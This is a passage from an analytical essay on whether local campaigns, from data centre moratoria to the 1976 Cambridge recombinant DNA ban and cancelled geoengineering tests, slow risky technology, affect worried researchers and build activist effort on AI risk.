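Masley says that companies train the most advanced systems at perhaps a dozen campuses, and that no local ban has yet affected any of them. Blocking such a campus would matter more than blocking a data centre of the same size that only runs finished systems for customers.

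How much blocking a data centre slows AI depends on the company's rivals. If a blocked campus sets the leading company back six months but the next company is only two months behind, the world gets the new system from that rival, two months late. Blocking one site can therefore delay the leader a lot without slowing the frontier much, unless campaigners block the rivals' sites too. The leader could also move the training to another of its campuses and give its customers less computing power for a while.

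Most training campuses are hard to target with a local campaign because companies often build them where few people live nearby to object. Masley's exception is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. In *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, Tilton (2026) found that bans were mostly in metropolitan areas even though more facilities were going to rural areas.

The campus in New Mexico might be a counterexample. If OpenAI intended to train its systems there, local opposition has helped take a large frontier site out of use for two years or more. But OpenAI has other sites and can train on whichever is ready first.

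### Where the blocked projects go

It is easy to find data centres that have moved within the United States after being opposed locally. The AI Now Institute supports moratoria, but it acknowledges in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers Until Public Protections Are in Place* that some developers respond by moving to nearby districts with weaker protections. Its example is a project that the developer moved across the state line after opposition in Memphis. The move may have helped people in Memphis, though a short distance gives limited protection from air pollution. It did nothing to slow AI, except perhaps by delaying the data centre's opening.

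Critics of the moratoria expect blocked projects to move elsewhere nearly every time. Masley's impression is that the large AI companies seldom fight local opposition, because other counties usually compete for a project that one county rejects. The Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth* predicts the same for states. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, expects the November elections to move investment from some states to others.

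Some towns have begun to adopt moratoriums on data centres when developers look at sites nearby. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August after developers had approached its neighbours, although nobody had proposed a data centre in Harpersville itself. If enough places do this, a developer will run out of good alternatives nearby. The next site may be further from a power line or a gas pipeline, which would delay the project and make it more expensive.

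There is much less evidence that projects have moved abroad. ITIF (2026), a think tank that favours technological innovation, warned that New York's moratorium could push investment overseas, but this was a prediction made the day after the governor announced the moratorium. A company leaving New York can go to Ohio or Pennsylvania, where it is under the same national laws and can keep its suppliers and customers. A national ban would give companies a stronger reason to leave the country.

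Such moves are hard to prove, as an older case from the Netherlands shows. Meta planned a very large data centre on farmland at Zeewolde. The town council approved it in December 2021, but a local party that opposed the project won the council election in March 2022, and members of the Dutch parliament pressed the government not to sell the state's part of the land. Meta gave up the site that July. In the meantime it had announced a large data centre at Talavera de la Reina in Spain. Spain may have received some of the computers intended for Zeewolde, but Meta was building in several countries and might well have chosen Talavera anyway.

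### Slower training or dearer use

AI companies use computers both to train new systems and to run finished ones for customers. People who fear powerful AI mostly want to slow training, but a building permit doesn't usually specify which use the computers are for, and the company decides that afterwards.

Masley thinks moratoria would mostly affect ordinary customers, by making AI slower and more expensive for them, while the most advanced systems kept improving. He considers this a bad trade because the public would have less experience of what AI can do.

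A company with 100 units of computing power might use 60 for training and 40 for customers. If a moratorium leaves it with 5 fewer units and it keeps 60 for training, its customers lose an eighth of their supply. If it cuts both uses in proportion, training slows by 5 per cent. A company in a close race with others would be tempted to protect its training.

But a company can't protect training forever at its customers' expense, since it needs their money to pay for the next campus. Training may also be too large to shield completely. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026) quotes a SemiAnalysis analyst as saying in January 2026 that training still used most of AI's electricity. Masley is probably right about small losses, which companies can pass on to customers, but a large national shortage would affect training too.

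Campaigns might also slow AI by frightening investors. American technology shares fell sharply after many candidates who had campaigned against data centres won in the elections of 3 November. *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing* (Sean, 2026) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that about 30 per cent of the capacity due in 2028 was at risk of a pause. If investors demand a higher return because permits have become uncertain, companies will build fewer data centres, even in states that welcome them.

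In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) doubt that the elections caused the crash, which wiped out about $3 trillion in value. AI shares had already fallen in October, after the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus expect slower building to push developers towards more useful products. The timing suggests that both explanations are partly true, and nobody can yet say how much of any slowdown in investment the campaigns caused.

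### The dispute over a national moratorium

The AI Now Institute argues for a federal moratorium on data centres because local ones don't solve a collective action problem. A data centre can raise electricity bills for everyone its utility serves, so a town that refuses one may still pay for it if a neighbouring town accepts. In December 2025, more than 250 environmental organisations asked Congress for a national halt, according to Gizmodo. They mainly cite local and environmental harm, which a halt could reduce even if it hardly slowed AI progress.

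Some opponents of the bill are more confident than many of its supporters that it would slow AI. Koopman and Frazier (2026) write in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers* that "Pausing data centers is pausing AI", and they object for that reason. They also argue that the bill would ration progress through politics without gaining time for safety. They overstate the effect, since existing data centres would keep running, but a national ban is the only measure in the table that could slow AI by several months.

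Masley thinks a national moratorium on building data centres might be good policy if it came with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up, and that anything less won't slow AI much. The controls matter because Chinese companies would keep building during an American ban, which could erode the American lead. In 2025 the United States had roughly five times as much AI computing power as China, so a one-year ban probably wouldn't put China ahead in computing power, but a ban of several years might.

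Other people who want to stop dangerous AI oppose the bill for practical reasons. A temporary ban leaves companies free to improve their methods, order chips and build power stations. They could expand very quickly when the ban ended, and the most dangerous systems might arrive suddenly instead of gradually. These critics would rather put their political effort into an international agreement that limits the AI systems themselves.

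Other technologies offer little support for the fear that AI progress would jump suddenly after a ban ends, an effect often called overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a pause followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. AI could be different, because a company can fill an empty building with chips much faster than engineers can design a new kind of car. Even so, a jump back to the old trend would only cancel the delay. A ban would leave the world worse off than no ban only if the jump overshot the trend or caught people less prepared.

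Brookings, an American research institute, argues that moratoria work only if officials use the time to collect data, make projects more transparent and bring residents and companies together. New York's order partly follows this advice. According to Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, officials have up to a year to work out how to measure the effects of large data centres on electricity and water. The order doesn't ask them to study what the AI running in those data centres might do.

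## What local campaigns do to researchers who share the concern

A campaign against a laboratory or a data centre also affects the people who work there, and some of them fear the technology too. These concerned researchers often notice dangers before anyone else does, and they usually have to design the precautions. Drexler thought that attempts at suppression would alienate them, but this is only one of at least four possible effects:

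1. Hostility: researchers come to see the campaigners as opponents and stop discussing their own worries in public.
2. Selective exit: the worried researchers leave the field and the unworried ones stay.
3. Relocation: researchers carry on in a place with fewer restrictions, as a few stem-cell scientists did.
4. Stronger insiders: employers start listening to the worried researchers, and the campaign leads to rules that researchers can accept.

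### When the worried leave

Suppose that 30 of the 100 researchers in a field are worried about its dangers, and a campaign makes the work feel shameful. The worried researchers already had doubts, so half of them leave, but only 7 of the other 70 do. Of the 78 who remain, 15 are worried, so the worried share has fallen from 30 per cent to about 19 per cent.

Whether this makes the world less safe depends on what the worried researchers were doing. If each unworried researcher adds one unit of risk and each worried one adds v units, where v is negative for someone who prevents more risk than they cause, the departures remove 7 + 15v units. Total risk rises only if v is below −7/15, meaning the average worried researcher was preventing, on net, more than about half as much risk as an unworried one causes. This is plausible for people who design containment systems, but less so for people who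 do the same experiments as their unworried colleagues.

But employers usually fill vacancies. If 22 unworried recruits replace the people who left, the worried share falls to 15 per cent and total risk rises by 15(1 − v) units, so the campaign increases risk whenever the worried researchers were even slightly safer than their replacements. Selective exit is therefore most harmful in fields with many eager applicants.

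A ban in one town might raise the share of worried researchers among those who stay, because the researchers keenest to do the forbidden experiments have the most reason to leave. If 3 worried researchers and 35 others moved away, the worried share in the town would rise to 44 per cent. The share in the whole field would stay at 30 per cent, and the 38 who moved would be working in places with looser rules.

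### The scientists' own pause

The dispute over recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a useful test case because researchers themselves raised the alarm. Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might carry cancer-causing genes into people. Berg was indignant but backed away from the experiment, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Two years later other scientists found a much easier way to do such experiments. Researchers began phoning Berg for materials, often for what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found they hadn't thought about the risks at all.

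In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most, such as those that might make bacteria toxic or resistant to antibiotics. No harm had yet occurred, and no law required anyone to comply. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) says that, as far as anybody can tell, everyone complied.

About 150 molecular biologists then met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. They left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda, and critics have asked whether they mainly wanted to avoid tougher rules from outside.

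The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment from P1 to P4. The guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH funding.

### The moratorium in Cambridge

The campaign in Cambridge began partly with concerned researchers. When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second most secure kind, some of its biologists objected, and scientists who feared the research invited a city councillor to a university meeting about it. They had allies in Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had already told the Asilomar participants to involve the public.

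A local newspaper took up the story, and it reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. The chair of the university's biohazards committee told the paper that there was no reason to talk just about Cambridge, because if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains how the council made this global danger a local one by asking what would go down the drains and treating the research as a matter of public health, over which Massachusetts towns had broad powers.

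The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July. Vellucci asked the scientists to guarantee that there was no risk, which nobody could do, and proposed banning all recombinant DNA work for at least two years. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist, replied that the ban would stop nearly every experiment in the biochemistry department, including many that no one had ever called dangerous.

As a compromise, the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by another three months, and appointed a board of residents to study the risks.

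Scheffler describes the moratorium as a halt to all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The narrower version is probably right, because McGinn (1976) reported in *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban* that by December only one Harvard researcher had felt its effects directly.

### The review board and the ordinance

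The review board included a nun, an engineer and a community activist, but nobody who did this kind of research. Its members visited laboratories and held a debate between two Nobel laureates, David Baltimore of MIT, who supported the research, and George Wald of Harvard, who opposed it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Meanwhile, scientists set up stalls in the street to explain their work.

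In January 1977 the board unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations on 7 February by nine votes to none, so even Vellucci voted for them.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. Laboratories also had to train their staff, test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, report unusual illnesses and try to detect whether the organisms were surviving in workers' intestines. P3 experiments required specially weakened bacteria, and the ordinance banned anything more hazardous. A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close it.

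### How scientists on both sides reacted

Several people who had first called for caution became hostile to regulation. Maxine Singer, an organiser of Asilomar, told the Cambridge hearing that she was surprised to find herself "among those who are not concerned". Berg wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and told a Californian legislator that he was "unalterably opposed" to a bill that would have made rules like the NIH's permanent. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), Norton Zinder, another Asilomar organiser, lobbied hard against a restrictive bill in New York until the governor vetoed it.

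This looks like the alienation that Drexler predicted, but the campaigns were not the only cause. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, already regretted it at Asilomar, more than a year before the Cambridge hearings. By February 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies that showed no sign of harm, which gave him good reason to worry less. Much of the scientists' anger was also about the bills in Congress, which would have affected every laboratory in the country.

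Hostility can also discourage researchers from raising concerns in the future. When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said he didn't know what he would do if he had to choose again. He later became proud of Asilomar, but a young researcher who watched him spend years at hearings instead of doing experiments might well have decided to keep quiet.

Supporting the campaign also hurt scientists' relationships with their colleagues. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, testified in Cambridge that people in his laboratory got sick and that his colleagues poured salmonella down the drain. He recalls in Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) that for some years colleagues he knew well walked past him without saying hello. He stayed at MIT for half a century but remained "the black sheep" of the department.

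Far fewer researchers relocated than scientists had feared. Baltimore predicted that many top researchers would leave the city, but the chairman of Harvard's biology department said he didn't know anyone who would. The ban had directly affected only one researcher, Tom Maniatis, who was trying to copy a mammalian gene. He moved to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, which Watson directed, and succeeded there in a converted kitchen.

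Maniatis accepted a job at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) soon after reading that Cambridge had extended its moratorium. *Tom Maniatis*, a profile by Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology, calls his time at Caltech probably the most productive of his career. His laboratory there also had strict containment, so the move probably did not make his work much more dangerous. He later returned to Harvard. Another Harvard scientist, Walter Gilbert, did important cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British centre for biological warfare research, because he feared that the Cambridge rules would delay him.

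The Cambridge dispute doesn't seem to have driven away many researchers who shared the concern. Those who went elsewhere were eager to do the experiments, while King, a critic, stayed. However, Cambridge is a poor test, because scientists who quietly chose another subject would have left little trace.

### The biotechnology industry

Cambridge now has more than 250 biotechnology companies, despite the ordinance. Scientists disliked it at first, and Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that it banned work he could legally have done under the NIH's rules.

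Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, arrived first. An investor warned the company in 1980 about the local biohazards committee, but Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers found neighbouring towns unpredictable, whereas in Cambridge the fight was already over. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected mainly to a proposed annual review of its permit, which could have closed an expensive new building at any time, and the council agreed to an annual inspection instead.

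The Genetics Institute, a company that Ptashne co-founded, learned the same lesson by trying two other cities first. Somerville had no rules on recombinant DNA, and after 200 worried residents came to a meeting, the city refused a permit and seemed ready to ban the work. The company opened in Boston, where it faced another round of hearings, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Its chief executive recalled that Vellucci privately promised to "roast" the company at the public hearing but said he wanted it in Cambridge for the jobs and taxes.

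Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's biosafety ordinance, the strictest in the country, created a business-friendly environment and anchored the industry there. The choice of Cambridge over Somerville fits their argument well. But the ordinance was probably not the main reason for the industry's success, since companies would have wanted to be near Harvard and MIT anyway, and Genentech was growing quickly in California under weaker rules. It is better supported that companies can tolerate strict rules if they know what the rules are.

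### Regulation and suppression

The city of Cambridge stopped some experiments for about seven months and then regulated them, keeping only the most hazardous work illegal. This resembles the selective delay that Drexler recommended, so it does not refute his argument against local suppression.

It does weaken his claim about alienation. Science for the People wanted a national moratorium, and Vellucci wanted a two-year ban, but their campaign ended in rules that most researchers came to accept. Neither side could have predicted this outcome in July 1976. If only suppression alienates researchers, campaigners can reduce the damage by giving the decision to a body with time to study the evidence and freedom to approve the research. The threat of a ban may even have helped, because it gave the scientists a reason to explain themselves to the public.

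However, the compromise was easier because the danger turned out to be small. The NIH relaxed its guidelines so much that Harvard no longer needed its P3 laboratory and turned the space into offices. A technology that looks more dangerous every year would put a review board under much greater strain. The ordinance would also have done little to protect the world if the experiments had been deadly, since Maniatis was doing them in New York.

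### Two experiments on cooling the climate

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight into space. Some climate scientists want to study it in case emissions cuts come too late. Others who are just as worried about climate change fear that it would weaken the pressure to cut emissions and disrupt the weather or food supplies. Large-scale use could affect everyone, but small tests usually have no noticeable effect beyond the site.

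The Keutsch Group, a Harvard research team, planned to study how particles behave in the stratosphere through a project called SCoPEx. It proposed a balloon flight from northern Sweden in June 2021 that would test only the equipment. The group stressed that the flight would release no particles and noted that more than 300 stratospheric balloons had flown in 2019.

In February the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups asked for the flight to be cancelled. They objected to the technology itself, so assurances about the equipment could not satisfy them. The council's *Petition* says there were no acceptable reasons for allowing the project "in Sweden or elsewhere".

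The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight at the end of March. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the project's advisory committee had also called for a delay so that Swedes could discuss the plans first.

In its public statement, the research team fully supported the committee and promised to listen. But David Keith, a physicist on the project, called the decision "a setback", according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021), and said that the group was considering a move to the United States, as The Harvard Crimson reported. Moving was difficult because few operators had the equipment for a balloon that had to carry 600 kilograms to an unusually low altitude and come down on land. Harvard ended the project in March 2024, and it is unclear how much the Swedish opposition contributed.

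A few months later the city of Alameda, California, stopped a cloud-brightening experiment. Researchers from the University of Washington were spraying tiny particles of sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, an aircraft carrier that is now a museum. In *California city votes to block solar geoengineering experiment*, Begert (2024) calls it the first outdoor experiment of its kind in the country.

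City officials halted the spraying in May after reading about it in the news, according to CBS News' *Alameda nixes climate geoengineering experiment*. They said the spraying broke the museum's lease. Experts working for the city then found little or no risk to health or the environment, but on 5 June the council voted unanimously to end the experiment, as Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports.

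Researchers could conclude from these decisions that disclosing their plans doesn't help. The Harvard team announced its plans in advance and set up an independent committee to review them, while the team in Alameda started without the council's knowledge, and both were stopped. In 2022 the founder of an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone. The Swedish decision did not cause this, but if campaigns stop only the researchers who ask for permission, people who don't ask will do more of the remaining work.

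### How staff at AI companies have responded

There is much less evidence about AI, partly because most of the campaigns are recent. The clearest sign of support from inside the industry is the Guardrails Alliance, a political group that ordinary employees of the largest AI companies organised to demand more oversight. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) contrasts the alliance's small donations with the $140 million that the industry-backed group Leading the Future had at its launch, reportedly including $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

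Some employees have also supported state-level rules. In September 2024 more than a hundred current and former staff of leading AI companies asked California's governor to sign a bill requiring safety plans for the most expensive AI systems. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a milder law that the AI company Anthropic had endorsed. This local law directly strengthened the position of worried insiders by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks.

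Worried staff have resigned too, but the best-known cases had little to do with campaigners. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. His move lowered the share of worried staff at OpenAI and raised it at Anthropic. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned, warning publicly that the world was in peril and saying he hoped to study poetry. His departure is closer to selective exit, because he was leaving the field.

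Protest can also make staff feel threatened. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by someone who had been involved with Stop AI, a protest group that says it is committed to non-violence. An employee who sympathises with the group's aims might still be less willing to talk to its members after that.

These cases can't show how most employees feel, because people who sign letters or resign in public are unusual. They also concern AI safety much more than data centres. An engineer who wants strict safety tests may see a dispute over water use as a distraction, particularly if the campaigners get their facts wrong. Masley's corrections of false claims about data centres are an example from outside the companies.

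### A stigma that follows researchers

Some people who fear AI think researchers can escape any local rule by moving to another country. They have proposed a fierce, worldwide moral stigma against AI research that would last for decades and need no treaty or police.

The 1974 pause is the best evidence that informal pressure can cross borders. Scientists in many countries stopped their experiments because respected colleagues asked them to, whereas the Cambridge moratorium did not apply in New York. But the pause lasted less than a year, and the letter that requested it condemned particular experiments without condemning the people who did them. The letter also promised a conference to decide what should happen next.

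Personal stigma was less effective. Maniatis told the Lasker Foundation that students confronted him in the corridors at Harvard and that people saw his work as "self-serving and morally unforgivable". He then moved to a laboratory whose director welcomed him, and his career flourished. King had sided with the public, and his colleagues shunned him for years. Researchers care most about what their peers and employers think, so public stigma may not change much unless those peers come to share it.

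Making the stigma worldwide would be even harder. A government that considers AI vital to its security can give researchers money and prestige, and can dismiss foreign criticism as an attempt to hold the country back. If the stigma existed only in some countries, researchers could escape it by moving.

Even a successful stigma might drive out the wrong people, since it hurts those with a conscience most. In the earlier example, if the stigma also put off recruits, nobody would replace the 22 researchers who left, and total risk would probably fall even though a smaller share of the field was worried. If the pay was good enough to attract unworried replacements, risk would rise. A stigma would therefore do more good by discouraging students from entering the field than by shaming those already in it.

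Stigmatizing the whole field would also stigmatize the employees who founded the Guardrails Alliance and the people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They would have less reason to warn the public if the public already despised them. Condemning only specific experiments, as Berg's letter did, would avoid much of this, but leading researchers would first have to agree on which experiments are too dangerous.

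## What local campaigns do to activists' effort

Drexler thought that a hopeless campaign would also be a serious loss for activists, because it would absorb work and passion that they could have put into a better strategy. This assumes that activists have a fixed amount of effort, so that attending an evening zoning hearing leaves them less time for the global problem.

Organisers tend to believe the opposite, that a winnable campaign creates effort, because it recruits newcomers, teaches them to speak in public and read a permit, and leaves an organisation behind. Lois Gibbs, who called Shintech a national test case, fits this view. In 1978 Gibbs had no political experience and lived in Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, next to a buried chemical dump. After the residents won their relocation, Gibbs founded a national organisation to help other communities fight toxic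 waste. But famous activists are a biased sample, since few people write about residents who stopped campaigning after they won.

### When a local campaign adds effort

Suppose N people each spend h hours on a local campaign. A share f of them would otherwise have spent those hours on the global problem. A share g go on to the global problem afterwards because of the campaign, for k hours each. The effort that goes into the global problem changes by

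N(gk − fh).

Drexler's view amounts to saying that f is high and g is close to zero.

Suppose 1,000 residents each spend 40 hours fighting a data centre. If 1 per cent of them would otherwise have spent that time working on the dangers of AI, the campaign takes 400 hours away from that work. If 2 per cent later join a group concerned with those dangers and give it 50 hours each, the campaign adds 1,000 hours. But if 100 experienced AI safety volunteers each spend 40 hours on the same fight instead of their usual work, AI safety loses 4,000 hours, and their return afterwards isn't a gain because they were already volunteering.

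For AI, f is probably low among residents, because few opponents of data centres mention dangerous AI when pollsters ask for their reasons. Some of them would have worked on a different global problem, though. Seattle became the largest American city with a data centre moratorium after months of organising by local groups, including the climate group 350 Seattle (Waging Nonviolence, 2026). Its members could have spent those months campaigning against coal or oil. They may not see this as a loss, since data centres also add to emissions.

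The idea of a fixed stock fits specialists much better. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank, estimates that the whole field of AI safety governance has about 45 organisations and 500 people. Only about a fifth of them mainly try to persuade policymakers and the public, and the rest do research. If ten of those hundred or so advocates moved to zoning disputes, the field would lose about a tenth of its capacity for persuasion. The essay's author does advocacy for a living and advises readers to discount the argument accordingly.

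### Whether one action leads to another

Psychologists call the effect of one action on the next "spillover", and they have found it in both directions.

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published an experiment in which they asked Californians to put a large, ugly road safety billboard on their front lawns. About 17 per cent agreed when this was the first request. Agreement was 76 per cent among people whom the researchers had asked two weeks earlier to display a small road safety sign, and about 47 per cent among those first asked to sign a petition on an unrelated cause, keeping California beautiful. The petition result gives some hope that local campaigners will take up a different cause. But each group contained only about 25 people, and later experiments generally found smaller effects.

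Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies decisions about risk, found something closer to Drexler's fear among American farmers in the 1990s. Farmers who worried about climate change tended to alter how they farmed, protect themselves against price changes or support government action, but seldom did more than one of these. Weber called this the single-action bias, in which the first step relieves the worry, so people stop. Some of the farmers may have been sensible, since a farmer with good insurance has less need of new crops. If the danger is global, blocking a data centre doesn't reduce a resident's need for further action in the same way, but the resident may feel the same relief.

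A 2019 meta-analysis of experiments on environmental behaviour, by Alexander Maki and colleagues, found that getting people to do one green thing slightly increased their intention to do others but made them slightly less likely to do so. The first action was more likely to encourage a second when the two were similar. This suggests that someone who has opposed one data centre is more likely to oppose another than to lobby for a treaty on AI.

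Most of these experiments concern small acts, such as saving electricity or signing something, so they provide little evidence about people who spend a year running a campaign with their neighbours.

### How campaigns recruit and keep people

The best evidence on committed activists comes from Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that took mostly white students from the North to Mississippi to register black voters. It was dangerous, and many applicants withdrew after the organisers accepted them. The sociologist Doug McAdam used the application forms to compare 720 people who went with 239 who withdrew. Both groups believed strongly in the cause. Those who went were more likely to know other participants, belong to political organisations and have experience of activism.

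About twenty years later, McAdam traced 212 of the participants and 118 of those who had withdrawn. The participants had been more politically active since. One of them, Mario Savio, led the Free Speech Movement at Berkeley a few months after leaving Mississippi. The two groups were not identical to begin with, so the summer may not explain all the difference, but comparing them provides much better evidence than a list of famous activists.

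Freedom Summer supports the organisers' view, because a campaign in one state led its student volunteers to work on other causes later. But those students had travelled a long way to help strangers, whereas most opponents of a data centre are defending their own town.

Activists can also form their beliefs after they join a campaign. The sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed American anti-abortion activists and found that many had no firm view on abortion when they first took part. They came along with a friend or through their church, and their convictions developed later. A resident who joins a campaign over electricity bills might start to worry about AI itself, but probably only if other members talk about it.

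Showing people effects close to home is a good way to attract newcomers. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, of adverts inviting people to a local talk. The trial covered more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions and pictures of floods close to home worked better. The trial measured responses to the adverts, so it doesn't show who was still active a year later.

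Local events may also help a national campaign. Since spring 2026, volunteers across Britain have been showing a 50-minute film about climate change and the loss of nature to build support for a televised emergency briefing by the government. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of attendees felt more motivated to act. Each extra screening in a constituency was associated with 17 per cent higher odds that its member of parliament would sign the campaign's call in any given week, so five screenings were associated with roughly double the odds.

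The screenings may have persuaded some of these politicians, but volunteers probably organised more screenings where the politician was already sympathetic. Before the film began, 68 per cent of the audience were already extremely worried about climate change. The campaign mostly gave worried people something to do, which is useful but different from recruiting people who had never thought about the problem.

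### Which harms from AI move people to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has tested which dangers of AI make people willing to act. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to show different groups different harms, such as job losses, surveillance or extinction, and then measure both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

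*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on campaigning about AI, reports a preregistered randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. After participants read about the harms, environmental damage came top of an index of willingness to act, with a score of 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships scored 38, and human extinction came last with 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

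A score of exactly 100 for the top harm suggests the index ranks the harms against one another. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean 14 per cent of people would act on it, and the gap in behaviour could be much smaller than the gap in scores. The proposal warned that messages that work in an experiment might fail in a real campaign.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) describes an earlier test with 1,063 respondents in which extinction also came last, while jobs and children came top. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that everyday worries like these create the public demand that makes regulation possible.

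Both results suggest that local campaigns take few people away from work on extinction risk, because most of their members would never have joined it. But the results also suggest that g is low. If the risk of extinction motivates so few people, most local campaigners won't go on to work on it unless the campaign changes how they think about AI.

A campaign for AI policies may not need its supporters to agree on why AI is dangerous. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that Americans backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis, stronger export controls on chips and more say for citizens over data centres. Warnings from the heads of AI companies worked fairly well at persuading liberals that catastrophe was possible, but did not persuade conservatives. However, supporting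 a policy in a poll takes far less effort than campaigning for it.

### A march in London and a petition in Pennsylvania

PauseAI, an international group, campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. On 28 February 2026 it helped organise what was then the largest protest devoted to AI. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people, who marched past the London offices of several AI companies and demanded that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause.

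In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was abandoned. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* presents the contrast as a real-life example of Social Change Lab's result.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching through London takes most of a day. Attendance at public meetings would be a fairer measure. It would probably show a difference in the same direction, since some American towns have had to hold their meetings about data centres outdoors to fit everyone in.

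However, only part of the London crowd came for PauseAI's cause. *One year of PauseAI UK*, by the organiser of the British branch, says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group focused on the harms AI already causes, were there in equal numbers. That means about 150 people marched with PauseAI.

The same article says that attendance at PauseAI's British protests has doubled about every seven months. A commenter disputed this, saying that the number of people who came specifically for a pause grew from about 20 to 150 in two and a half years, which means it doubled about every ten months. Counting everyone at the London march shortens the doubling time to just under eight months, so the faster growth depends largely on Pull the Plug's supporters.

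Even at the faster rate, a march of 300 people would grow to only about 10,000 in three years. The British branch hopes for a march of a million, but it expects that drawing that many would take an AI disaster short of extinction.

### PauseAI's case for an international movement

PauseAI thinks experts have already argued well enough for controlling AI, and that politicians ignore the argument because voters don't press them. At its conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore wants to build groups of voters in many countries who will write to their representatives, consider the issue when they vote, and eventually make it worthwhile for governments to sign a treaty.

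The organisation expects effort to grow, because its organisers train volunteers to start new groups and train others in turn. By mid-2026 it had groups in more than fifteen countries and had spent less than $600,000 in three years. About 200 people were applying to volunteer every month, more than it could easily absorb. If that is right, it is short of organisers to train people, and a local campaign that produces good organisers would be worth more than its size suggests.

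PauseAI's local groups lobby their own politicians for an international agreement rather than a halt in one country. The organisation also uses more familiar worries to draw people in. One of its 2026 campaigns starts with jobs and moves on to catastrophe, and at the London march its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, welcomed people who had come out of concern for ethics, labour and art, as Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes.

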